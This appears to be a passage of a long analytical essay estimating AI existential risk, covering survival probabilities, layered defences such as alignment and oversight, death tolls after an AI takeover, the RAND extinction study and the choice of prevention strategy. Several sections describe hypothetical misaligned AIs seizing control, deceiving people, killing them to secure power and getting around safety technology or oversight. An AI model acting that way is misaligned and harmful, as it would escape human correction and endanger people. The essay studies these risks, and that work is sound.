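The case against oversight depends heavily on small risks adding up. If humanity faces a chance r of destruction in each year it reaches, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Risk each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
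| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The choice of horizon can therefore matter more than any disagreement about AI. Someone who expects a constant risk of 0.1% a year should give a p(doom) of about 7% by 2100, but 95% over the next 3,000 years. Most survey forecasts stop at 2100 or earlier, so they aren't comparable with the figures for the five imaginary people.

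The result also depends on the risk never falling. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving forever. If it fell more slowly, to half its initial level in the second century, a third in the third and so on, the chance of survival would still be about 67% after 3,000 years but eventually approach zero.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would settle at a low level. As long as AI systems seemed safe, researchers would make them more powerful, and each new ability might defeat the old safeguards. This is a good reason to expect repeated dangerous periods while AI improves rapidly, but the argument is much harder to apply to the year 4000. By then AI might have stopped improving, or well-tested AIs might be guarding against new ones.

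Uncertainty about whether the risk will last also affects the odds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk stays at 0.1% a year and a 50% chance that humanity soon makes AI permanently safe. The chance of surviving 3,000 years is then about 52%, and it never falls below 50% over longer periods, because the risk builds up only in the first case.

### Whether each layer stops every scenario

Cappelen and colleagues set aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. This avoids arguments about the details of any one scenario, but a safety layer that stops a sudden takeover may do little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

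The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this objection using Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Fairly weak AI could make society fragile if people used it everywhere, so a technical plateau might not prevent a catastrophe. Accidents might not lead to a ban either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had gradually reduced their reserves, but those in difficulty could borrow from others, so failures did not prompt stricter rules until the whole system was weak. The same could happen with AI if society kept absorbing small shocks until it no longer could.

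Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definitions allow for slow routes. If fairly weak AIs caused extinction over hundreds of years, they would count as powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the formula correct, but anyone who accepts the definition should think a technical plateau less likely, because it would have to prevent both superintelligence and every AI that could contribute to a slow decline into extinction.

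Alignment would stop an AI from deciding to kill everyone, but a government could still order an obedient AI to do it. Critch and Tsimerman describe five pathways to omnicide and point out that humanity survives only if it prevents all of them. One layer of protection is enough only if it blocks every pathway that the other layers leave open.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose both plateaus have failed and humanity faces either a sudden takeover or a slow decline.

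| | Sudden takeover | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment saves humanity | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that oversight does, if alignment doesn't | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that neither does | 10% | 81% |

If a sudden takeover and a slow decline are equally likely, the chance of destruction is 45.5%. If the danger is 90% likely to be a sudden takeover, the chance falls to 17.1%. Slow decline still accounts for nearly half of that chance, because people are much less likely to survive it than a takeover.

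The formula uses a single figure for how often oversight works, and that figure also depends on how likely each danger is. If takeover and slow decline start out equally likely, the correct figure is only 17%. Alignment usually stops takeovers, so if it has failed, the danger is probably a slow decline, which oversight prevents 10% of the time, compared with 50% for takeovers. A simple average of the two rates would give 30%. Estimating the odds of survival therefore requires some view of which broad kinds of danger are likely, though not a detailed story of how people would die.

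### Survival stories missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the method overestimates the risk if it leaves out ways to survive. He suggests a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humans would not oversee these AIs in any ordinary sense, but they might survive because no single AI would have enough power to destroy them, just as no single person has had enough power to destroy humanity so far.

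Adding a row for "other survival stories" wouldn't solve this, because nobody can judge the probability of something they haven't thought of. Dung suggests treating the result as an upper bound. Arguments that describe particular routes to destruction, such as Carlsmith's, would give a lower bound because they leave out other routes. If someone's lower bound exceeded their upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

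Cappelen and colleagues accept many competing AIs as a fifth story. If the alignment fan gave it a 20% chance of working if the other four failed, the risk would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a babysitter cancelling. The list is incomplete, but if the friend does stay away, the reason will probably be on it.

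The comparison with parties isn't very reassuring, because we know far more about why people skip parties than about how civilizations survive superhuman AI. The result also isn't an upper bound on every AI catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over an AI race without anyone building a powerful AI. Their formula would count this outcome as a technical plateau, and so as survival.

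### Failures that share a cause

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why layers of protection can be less useful than they look. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they fail independently, but a 10% chance if they always fail together. Dung and Mai examined seven methods of aligning AI and seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many methods could fail for the same reasons. For example, AI might improve too suddenly, or developers might refuse to make the sacrifices needed to make it safe.

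The conditional probabilities in the survival formula account for shared causes of failure only if people adjust their estimates to reflect those causes. The moderate optimist gives every layer a 50% chance of failing, whatever has already gone wrong. If each failure made the next more likely, so that the four layers failed 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the risk would be 16.8% instead of 6.25%.

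There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories independent in structure, but say that those to alignment and oversight partly overlap. A race between companies could both prevent a ban and leave too little time for safety research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that even a temporary ban would give more time for work on alignment and oversight, so its failure would make both less likely to work. But a ban could also hinder alignment. Workers who won one because they feared for their jobs might turn against alignment research too, believing it would lead to the systems that replace them.

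*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much the success of an AI pause depends on safety research elsewhere. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 99% without any slowdown. If the leader in AI pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls only to 94% when a foreign follower is half as productive at safety research, but to 47% if that follower also adopts half of the leader's progress. If the follower is as productive as the leader, the chance falls to 62%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the differences between them suggest that whether a pause works can depend on how well safety knowledge spreads.

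### What counts as surviving

Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a loss of political control alone, so humanity would survive in a future where AIs ruled the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The same future would be an existential catastrophe under the broader definition, which includes any permanent loss of control.

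Some of the futures they discuss under alignment are therefore AI takeovers, including one in which AIs run the world government and otherwise let people flourish. Suppose futures like this account for 20 percentage points of the alignment fan's 50% for alignment. If she counted them as failures, and oversight still worked 40% of the time, her risk would rise from 21.6% to 30.2%.

Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes such a future, but doubt that it would last. If competition for resources led AIs to push people down to bare subsistence, they ask, why wouldn't it lead them to keep pushing until people died? That question is reasonable for AIs that compete directly with people, but in the milder form of gradual disempowerment, people lose power while living comfortably.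 Cappelen and colleagues would probably call that survival, so their definition excludes some slow routes to existential catastrophe and makes the remaining danger look more concentrated in extinction.

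## The odds of living through a catastrophe

We can't infer how many people someone expects to survive an existential catastrophe from how likely she thinks it is. A few researchers have separately estimated the death toll of an AI takeover, and their answers range from about half of humanity to nearly everyone.

### Christiano's estimates

People often asked Paul Christiano, who wrote the two gradual stories in *What failure looks like*, how likely a really bad outcome was. The answer depended on what they meant, so in 2023 he published a set of estimates that separated dying from having a bad future. He counts an AI takeover that people survive as a bad future, even if life afterwards isn't terrible.

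He also distinguished between dying when powerful AI arrives and dying soon afterwards. People might survive the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and then die from something else because AI had sped up technological change so much. He wouldn't attribute these later deaths to AI, but he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

| Outcome | Probability |
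|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| … by systems that humans build | 15% |
| … by smarter systems that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy". Christiano warned that his numbers were good to only about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Of his estimates, only the 15% chance of takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his job.

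His damaged futures divide into takeovers that kill most people (11%), takeovers that most people survive for at least ten years (11%), mass death without a takeover (9%) and other mistakes (15%). His probability is spread almost evenly across these four endings, with an effective number of 3.9 out of a possible four. In more than half of the damaged futures, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

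One commenter gave takeover nearly the same probability as Christiano did, 24%, but put doom of every kind at only 31%, because the world seemed robust enough that only active effort would derail it. Takeover made up about three-quarters of the commenter's total probability of doom, compared with less than half of Christiano's. The commenter also gave a 33% chance that the future would fit none of the categories.

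### Why AIs might kill people

Christiano's figures imply that a takeover has roughly an even chance of killing most people. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar result in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, on average about half of the people alive at the time would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

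His definition of death affects the count. If an AI rewired people's brains against their will until they were effectively different people, he would count them as dead. He would not count someone as dead if the AI scanned their brain and ran it as software, provided they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection.

An AI might kill people to take power, or to keep power that wasn't yet secure. A weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because people could still stop it. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. Greenblatt guesses that fighting of this kind would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone, if industrial growth had not already done so.

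He considers industrial growth the largest danger. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. He estimates a 25% chance that this would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

An AI might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Its training would have involved people constantly, which could leave it with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and estimates an 8% chance that it leads to many deaths and a 4% chance that it leads to extinction.

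If we treat the three chances of extinction as independent, the total chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22%, close to his rounded 25%. He estimates that about 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases, so the average death toll is 25% + 75% × 35%, or about 51% of people.

Christiano thinks that if humanity died, the most likely reason would be that powerful AIs were fighting one another. AIs at peace would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI at war could be defeated if it waited, so it might take what it needed from people immediately. Nate Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly get too far ahead for the others to resist.

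### What it would cost to spare them

Both sides accept that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them. Greenblatt considers this outcome less than nearly certain because he thinks even a very weak reason might be enough for the AI to spare them.

He expects that protecting people would delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. A few distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay, but he puts the loss at less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. The AI could lose even less by wrecking the Earth's surface and keeping people in shelters, so survival might be unpleasant.

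Christiano makes the same point with money. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would pay far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or treat fictional characters well. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident an AI wouldn't care even that much about the civilization that created it.

The AI's concern for people might come from its training. It might also keep people alive to trade, since it could one day meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for them. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which beings that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade, Greenblatt guessed 60% and attributed the rest to direct concern.

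He puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight reason to spare people at 85%, and the chance that a slight reason isn't enough at 20%. It might not be enough because an impatient AI might object even to a month's delay, or because competing AIs might be unable to slow down together. An AI might also never get around to sparing people, as people often neglect things that take little effort but that they care about only a little. The chance that people survive industrial growth is then 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. Some AIs might care much more than slightly, and others might not want to expand quickly, so he raises the chance of avoiding mass death from this cause to 75%.

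*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish AI that spares people because they are useful to it. The AI trades with people if they can punish theft, and otherwise steals some of what they make but leaves the rest. People can also threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing. A patient AI then does better by paying them in advance.

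This protection depends on people making something that the AI wants. If machines replace human work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people could no longer protect themselves by threatening to stop working. Greenblatt's argument doesn't have this weakness. In it, people are useless to the AI but survive because keeping them alive takes few resources.

### Whether a little concern is enough

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer the extra galaxy.

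Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, where an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it was. People seem to have some concern of this kind. He doubts that they would wipe out an alien species to get its planet if they would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a poor guide to AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

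Soares also objected that an AI's weak preference about people would probably get distorted. The AI might want something that resembled people in certain ways, and living humans are unlikely to be the best way to satisfy that. Another commenter compared this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy. Soares was also sceptical that an AI would sell stored copies of people to aliens, and said that most versions of this would involve a step that people would call death.

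During the discussion, Greenblatt became a bit less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%, and raised the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from 25% to 35%. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If that 25% covers only industrial growth, and his other estimates are unchanged, the total chance of extinction after a takeover rises to about 32%.

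Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the first number in his calculation, an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people. One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but thought this chance was at most 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance that a slight reason exists and is enough from 68% to 10%.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An average death toll of 50% could mean that a typical AI takeover kills about half of humanity, or that half of all takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody. John-Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a pattern much closer to the second.

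Levin gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction of humanity lives on, as if in a zoo. He gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing less than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

Levin doesn't say how likely he thinks a takeover is, but the figures fit together if the first two groups are all takeovers, the third includes none, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group. The expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is then (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. On this reading, Levin thinks AI would almost never take over without killing many people, whereas Christiano expects most people to survive about half of all takeovers.

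One of Levin's arguments is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die and billions to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to choose a way of taking power that didn't require killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident.

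He also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. An AI that overcame humanity's defences would find the survivors much easier to kill.

Levin's third argument compares AI catastrophes to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. He thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity, and that a superintelligence would soon have far more power than it needed to kill everyone.

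The comparison is weaker than it looks, because passengers share one crash while humanity is spread across the planet. Death tolls cluster at the extremes when everyone's fate depends on a single cause. Suppose people live in 100 separate communities, each with a 50% chance of being wiped out. If their fates are independent, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 communities will be wiped out. If everything depends on whether one AI decides to spare people, either all of them die or none do.

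A superintelligence that controlled the whole world could be such a cause. A failed attack by a weaker AI, a pandemic that terrorists design with an AI's help, or a war between states would be much less like one, because there might be nobody able or willing to hunt down the survivors. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps 30% to 60% of Europe's population. Levin's argument is therefore stronger for takeovers than for the other routes that make up much of the dispersed view.

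Greenblatt disputes the idea that a takeover has to be violent. Coups often kill surprisingly few people, and an AI could gain power slowly without alarming anyone. In the AI 2027 scenario, killing people earlier would only have risked a stronger response, and by the time the AI did kill them, it hardly needed to. Commenters answered that coup leaders want people to rule over and need other countries to trade with them, while an AI might need neither.

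Even if death tolls cluster, outcomes with similar tolls could differ greatly in how good they are. Levin's 63% could include both a wonderful future and one in which a few people rule forever with obedient AI, since neither has to involve many deaths. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues that the value of the future is less likely to be near zero or near its maximum than many people in AI safety assume. It predicts gradual progress, trade with AIs and compromise among many groups. Someone could agree and still think a hostile superintelligence would kill either almost nobody or almost everybody.

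### The RAND study

Killing almost everyone is also very different from killing everyone. If each of the 100 communities had an independent 99% chance of dying, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. Forecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction often make this kind of argument. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a forecasting tournament participant who thought the most common objection was that killing nearly all humans is "incredibly difficult". Large populations already live in remote, harsh places, and an AI might not bother to go after them.

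Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by looking at nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

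| Method | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Diseases | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely |
| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that setting them all off would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive.

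A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill close to 100% of those infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to the report quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, this possibility might disprove the team's hypothesis, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

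The team found that to succeed with any of these methods, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after humans were gone. This is a conjunctive model because the AI would fail if any one of these conditions were missing. The team gave no probabilities.

The study covers whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. It also excludes every existential catastrophe other than complete extinction. The report includes the caveat that the methods could work better together. For instance, an AI could use a less deadly disease and then fire nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. The survivors of one catastrophe would also be more vulnerable to the next.

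### The reply from those who expect extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, responded in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* by asking why an AI much smarter than RAND's researchers would use only the three methods they examined. A commenter replied that the Observatory should have given a concrete example of another method. Greenblatt's account of industrial growth is one such example, and in it the AI would not have to aim at extinction, which was RAND's first requirement.

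The Observatory's more important objection is that RAND imagines an AI trying to kill everyone while people still run the world. The Observatory expects the AI to take control first, which might require very few deaths. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

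This greatly weakens RAND's conclusion. An AI in secure control would not need to hide its actions, and with enough robots it would already control factories and could maintain itself. Isolated communities would not be safe for long either. Of RAND's four requirements, only the aim of killing people would still be in doubt, and industrial growth might kill them even without that aim.

But the Dutch example also shows that control doesn't have to lead to extinction. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, while the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Once resistance had failed, who survived depended mainly on what the occupiers wanted.

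The same is true of the disagreement between Greenblatt and people such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to use up the Earth for its own purposes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found that 12 speakers gave 14 versions of the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. One step in that argument is the counting argument that most possible goals "have no place for humans". Greenblatt rejects the inference that an AI with misaligned goals would have no concern for humans at all, because it could be misaligned enough to take over and still be willing to give up a billionth of what it gained.

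Nobody can yet measure whether a future AI would have that much concern. The counting argument doesn't settle it, for the reasons Belrose and Pope gave, and Greenblatt's 85% is a guess. Evidence from today's systems may not help much, since an AI's preferences could change once it became far more capable and no longer needed people's approval.

The answer would change Ana's table a lot. She gives 9% to an AI that takes control and kills everyone, and 0.4% to one that takes control without killing everyone. If she accepted Greenblatt's original 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, the first figure would fall to about 2.4% and the second would rise to about 7%, though billions of people would die in some of those futures. AI takeover would still account for 94% of the danger she sees, but the share from extinction by AI would fall from 90% to less than a quarter.

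## What the answer changes for prevention

Ana would put most of her effort into preventing an AI takeover, while Ben would spread his more widely. How much their choices should differ depends on what the available measures can do.

### A targeted measure or a general one

Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures. The targeted measure removes 80% of the danger from the most likely scenario and none from the others. The general measure removes 20% of the danger from every scenario. These figures are illustrative.

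| How five scenarios share the danger | Cut from the targeted measure | Cut from the general measure |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 48% | 20% |
| 20% each | 16% | 20% |

The targeted measure is better whenever the largest scenario accounts for more than 25% of the danger, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Someone who attributes 40% of the danger to takeover and someone who attributes 90% to it should therefore both choose the targeted measure.

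But the government also has to know which scenario is the largest. If it targets one of the 10% scenarios instead, it removes only 8% of the danger. The targeted measure does as well on average as the general one only if the government has at least a 30% chance of picking the right scenario. If it picks blindly, it removes 16% on average, the same as when all five scenarios are equally likely. An official who can't tell which expert to believe should therefore choose the general measure for now, even if she is sure that one scenario holds most of the danger. She should also pay for research that could identify that scenario, since targeting it would remove 48% of the danger instead of 20%.

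Successful prevention also changes how the remaining danger is divided among scenarios. After the targeted measure has removed 48% of the danger, the scenario that was largest accounts for 12 of the remaining 52 points, or 23%. A second, equally effective measure against it would remove 18% of what is left, so the general measure would now be slightly better.

A measure can also apply to more scenarios than it seems to. Testing models properly removed 80% of Ben's total, because most of his scenarios shared a cause.

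### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide prevention by stage instead of by scenario. People can prevent a catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some of them survive and recover. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is

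p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any of the three would halve it. Lowering c by ten percentage points would cut the risk to 0.5%, but lowering g by ten points would cut it only to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times for a given amount of money. Nobody could do much to stop the damage from a large asteroid spreading, for instance, so it makes more sense to deflect the asteroid or secure food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, it makes sense to split a large budget among all three, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out.

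The paper classifies each risk by how it gets past each layer of defence. Two of its examples could both end in extinction but would call for different defences.

| | Terrorists release an engineered virus | An AI improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Why prevention fails | Somebody wants to cause harm | Nobody foresaw the danger |
| Why response fails | The disease keeps spreading from person to person | One sudden step gives the AI enormous power |
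| Why resilience fails | People carry the disease everywhere | The AI deliberately tries to reach everyone |

### Routes that nobody foresaw

Nobody can design a measure against a particular route to catastrophe before thinking of it. Some kinds of prevention help anyway, such as safety rules for all unfamiliar technology, regular searches for new dangers, and making sure warnings reach the people in charge. But response and resilience depend less on knowing the cause. Engineers can often restore a power grid without knowing whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI brought it down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest detecting damage early, responding quickly, and making plans that the disaster can't disable. A plan for a power cut, for example, shouldn't be stored on a computer.

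Suppose known routes and unknown routes each have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and can't both happen. Halving c for the known routes lowers the total risk from 2% to 1.5%, while halving g for both lowers it to 1%.

If an AI takes over in one step, people have few chances to respond, and if it wants to kill everyone, it can anticipate their plans for survival. Response and resilience, the layers most useful against unforeseen routes to catastrophe, may therefore be the weakest against a superhuman opponent. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should put nearly everything into prevention. Response and resilience are worth much more to someone who expects pandemics, cyberattacks and failing infrastructure, which are more likely to leave time to react and people to rebuild.

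The model covers only extinction, though. A shelter could keep people alive under a permanent dictatorship without helping them end it. Gradual disempowerment might never do damage visible enough to make people respond. It could resemble what Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues call a latent risk, where many people cause harm without knowing it, as they did with asbestos. Or it could be a commons risk, where people know about the harm but continue because each of them gains from it. Better monitoring might help with a latent risk, but preventing harm from a commons risk requires people to agree to stop.

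All three layers can also share a weakness. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs. The airport was so crowded that planes couldn't use the separate taxiing and take-off routes that would normally have kept them apart. Bales's polycrisis would similarly damage a whole society's defences, so preventing it could reduce the risk from many other dangers.

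### A halt, many small measures, or resilience

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that the people we love will very probably die unless the international community intervenes. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, they propose in the book to require international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, outlaw research that makes AI more capable, and have governments destroy rogue data centres if necessary.

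The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. They include monitoring computing power and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thinks relying on a worldwide halt is closer to risking everything on one measure.

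One commenter asked how these small measures could add up to delaying AGI by decades, or to building one that doesn't kill everyone. That depends on how much risk each one removes. Ten measures that each removed 10% of the remaining risk would together cut the total by 65%, while ten that each removed 1% would cut it by less than 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a result closer to the smaller figure, because they think anything short of a halt would leave the main problem unsolved. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* replies that the path to superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, partly because researchers will have seen weaker AIs misbehave.

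This argument is mostly about a single scenario. MacAskill also worries about human coups, but someone who believed that AI takeover was the only serious danger could still favour his approach, as long as she also believed that partial measures work against takeover.

Resilience fits the dispersed view more closely. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect very capable AI to remain widely available, so society will need protection that doesn't depend on every model being safe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they say AI use is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

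Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will slow AI's effects. They complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that a superintelligence would overcome these limits, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But their case for resilience is much weaker if those critics are right, because society would have little time to adapt and could face a superintelligence able to defeat its defences.

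### Whether a halt would block every route

A halt would be a fairly general measure, even though its best-known supporters are worried about one outcome. If nobody built a superhuman AI, it wouldn't matter which company would have made the fatal mistake, or how. A halt would also keep more capable tools away from terrorists and would-be dictators, and might slow the replacement of human workers.

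A halt to AI development would do less about AI that already exists. Companies could keep replacing workers with today's models, and governments could use them for surveillance. The collapse Kasirzadeh imagines doesn't require a superintelligence, so a halt might come too late to prevent it.

Suppose a successful halt would remove 95% of the danger in the two rows of Ana's and Ben's tables where AI systems take control, and half the danger in the other three. Ana's total would fall from 10% to about 0.8%, a cut of 92%. Ben's would fall to 3.65%, a cut of about 64%.

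The chance of achieving a halt matters too. A general measure that would remove 20% of the danger, but has only a 50% chance of being adopted, removes 10% on average. To do as well, a halt would need about an 11% chance of success for Ana and about 16% for Ben. These thresholds are fairly close, even though Ana and Ben disagree completely about what a catastrophe would look like. If the general measure would remove only 2% of the danger, with the same chance of adoption, a halt would need a 1% chance for Ana and 1.6% for Ben. So the choice depends much more on whether a halt is achievable, and how well the alternatives work, than on how the danger is divided among scenarios.

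These thresholds assume that a failed attempt does no harm. MacAskill thinks a worldwide halt is extremely unlikely and could backfire. If only the leading companies stopped, others could catch up, and more companies would be racing if development resumed before anyone had learned to control an AI's goals. Arguing for a halt may also make other measures harder to fund. MacAskill recalls a potential donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but who thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea. Enforcing a halt might also make one of the other scenarios more likely, because an attack on a rogue data centre could start a war.

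A halt also has to last. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a ban on anything more powerful than current systems would have a fuzzy boundary. Governments could avoid that problem by banning all machine learning, or even programming languages, but would have to give up far more. None of the historical examples of people learning from technological accidents has lasted close to a thousand years. A shorter halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make AI safe.

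### A strategy for each way of surviving

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the best strategy also depends on how humanity is most likely to survive. They recommend a different strategy for each of their four survival stories.

| How humanity survives | What to work on |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | Lesser harms, such as misinformation and people becoming too dependent on AI |
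| Humanity bans dangerous AI research | Turning accidents into support for a ban |
| Powerful AIs have no reason to destroy humanity | Better ways to shape AI goals, and treating AIs as partners with rights |
| People detect and disable dangerous AIs | Better monitoring and shutdown tools, and preventing accidents |

Some of this advice conflicts. Cappelen and his colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to ban further development. Companies later build an AI that gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have stopped development in time.

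They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, though they don't say people should let every accident happen. They suggest more work on what they call accident leveraging, which means making it more likely that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. Accident leveraging might favour laws that hold companies liable after an accident over laws that require a licence before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents. It would also mean blaming the whole industry instead of a few bad companies.

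The argument depends on the safety technology being useless against the later AI. Suppose the chance of a ban is 10% without the accident and 30% with it, and that a ban would remove the danger entirely. Without a ban or the technology, humanity has a 20% chance of being destroyed. Letting the accident happen would leave a 14% risk, compared with 18% if the technology prevented it but didn't help later. But if the technology also lowered the later risk from 20% to 15%, preventing the accident would leave a 13.5% risk and be the better choice even before counting the lives saved in the city.

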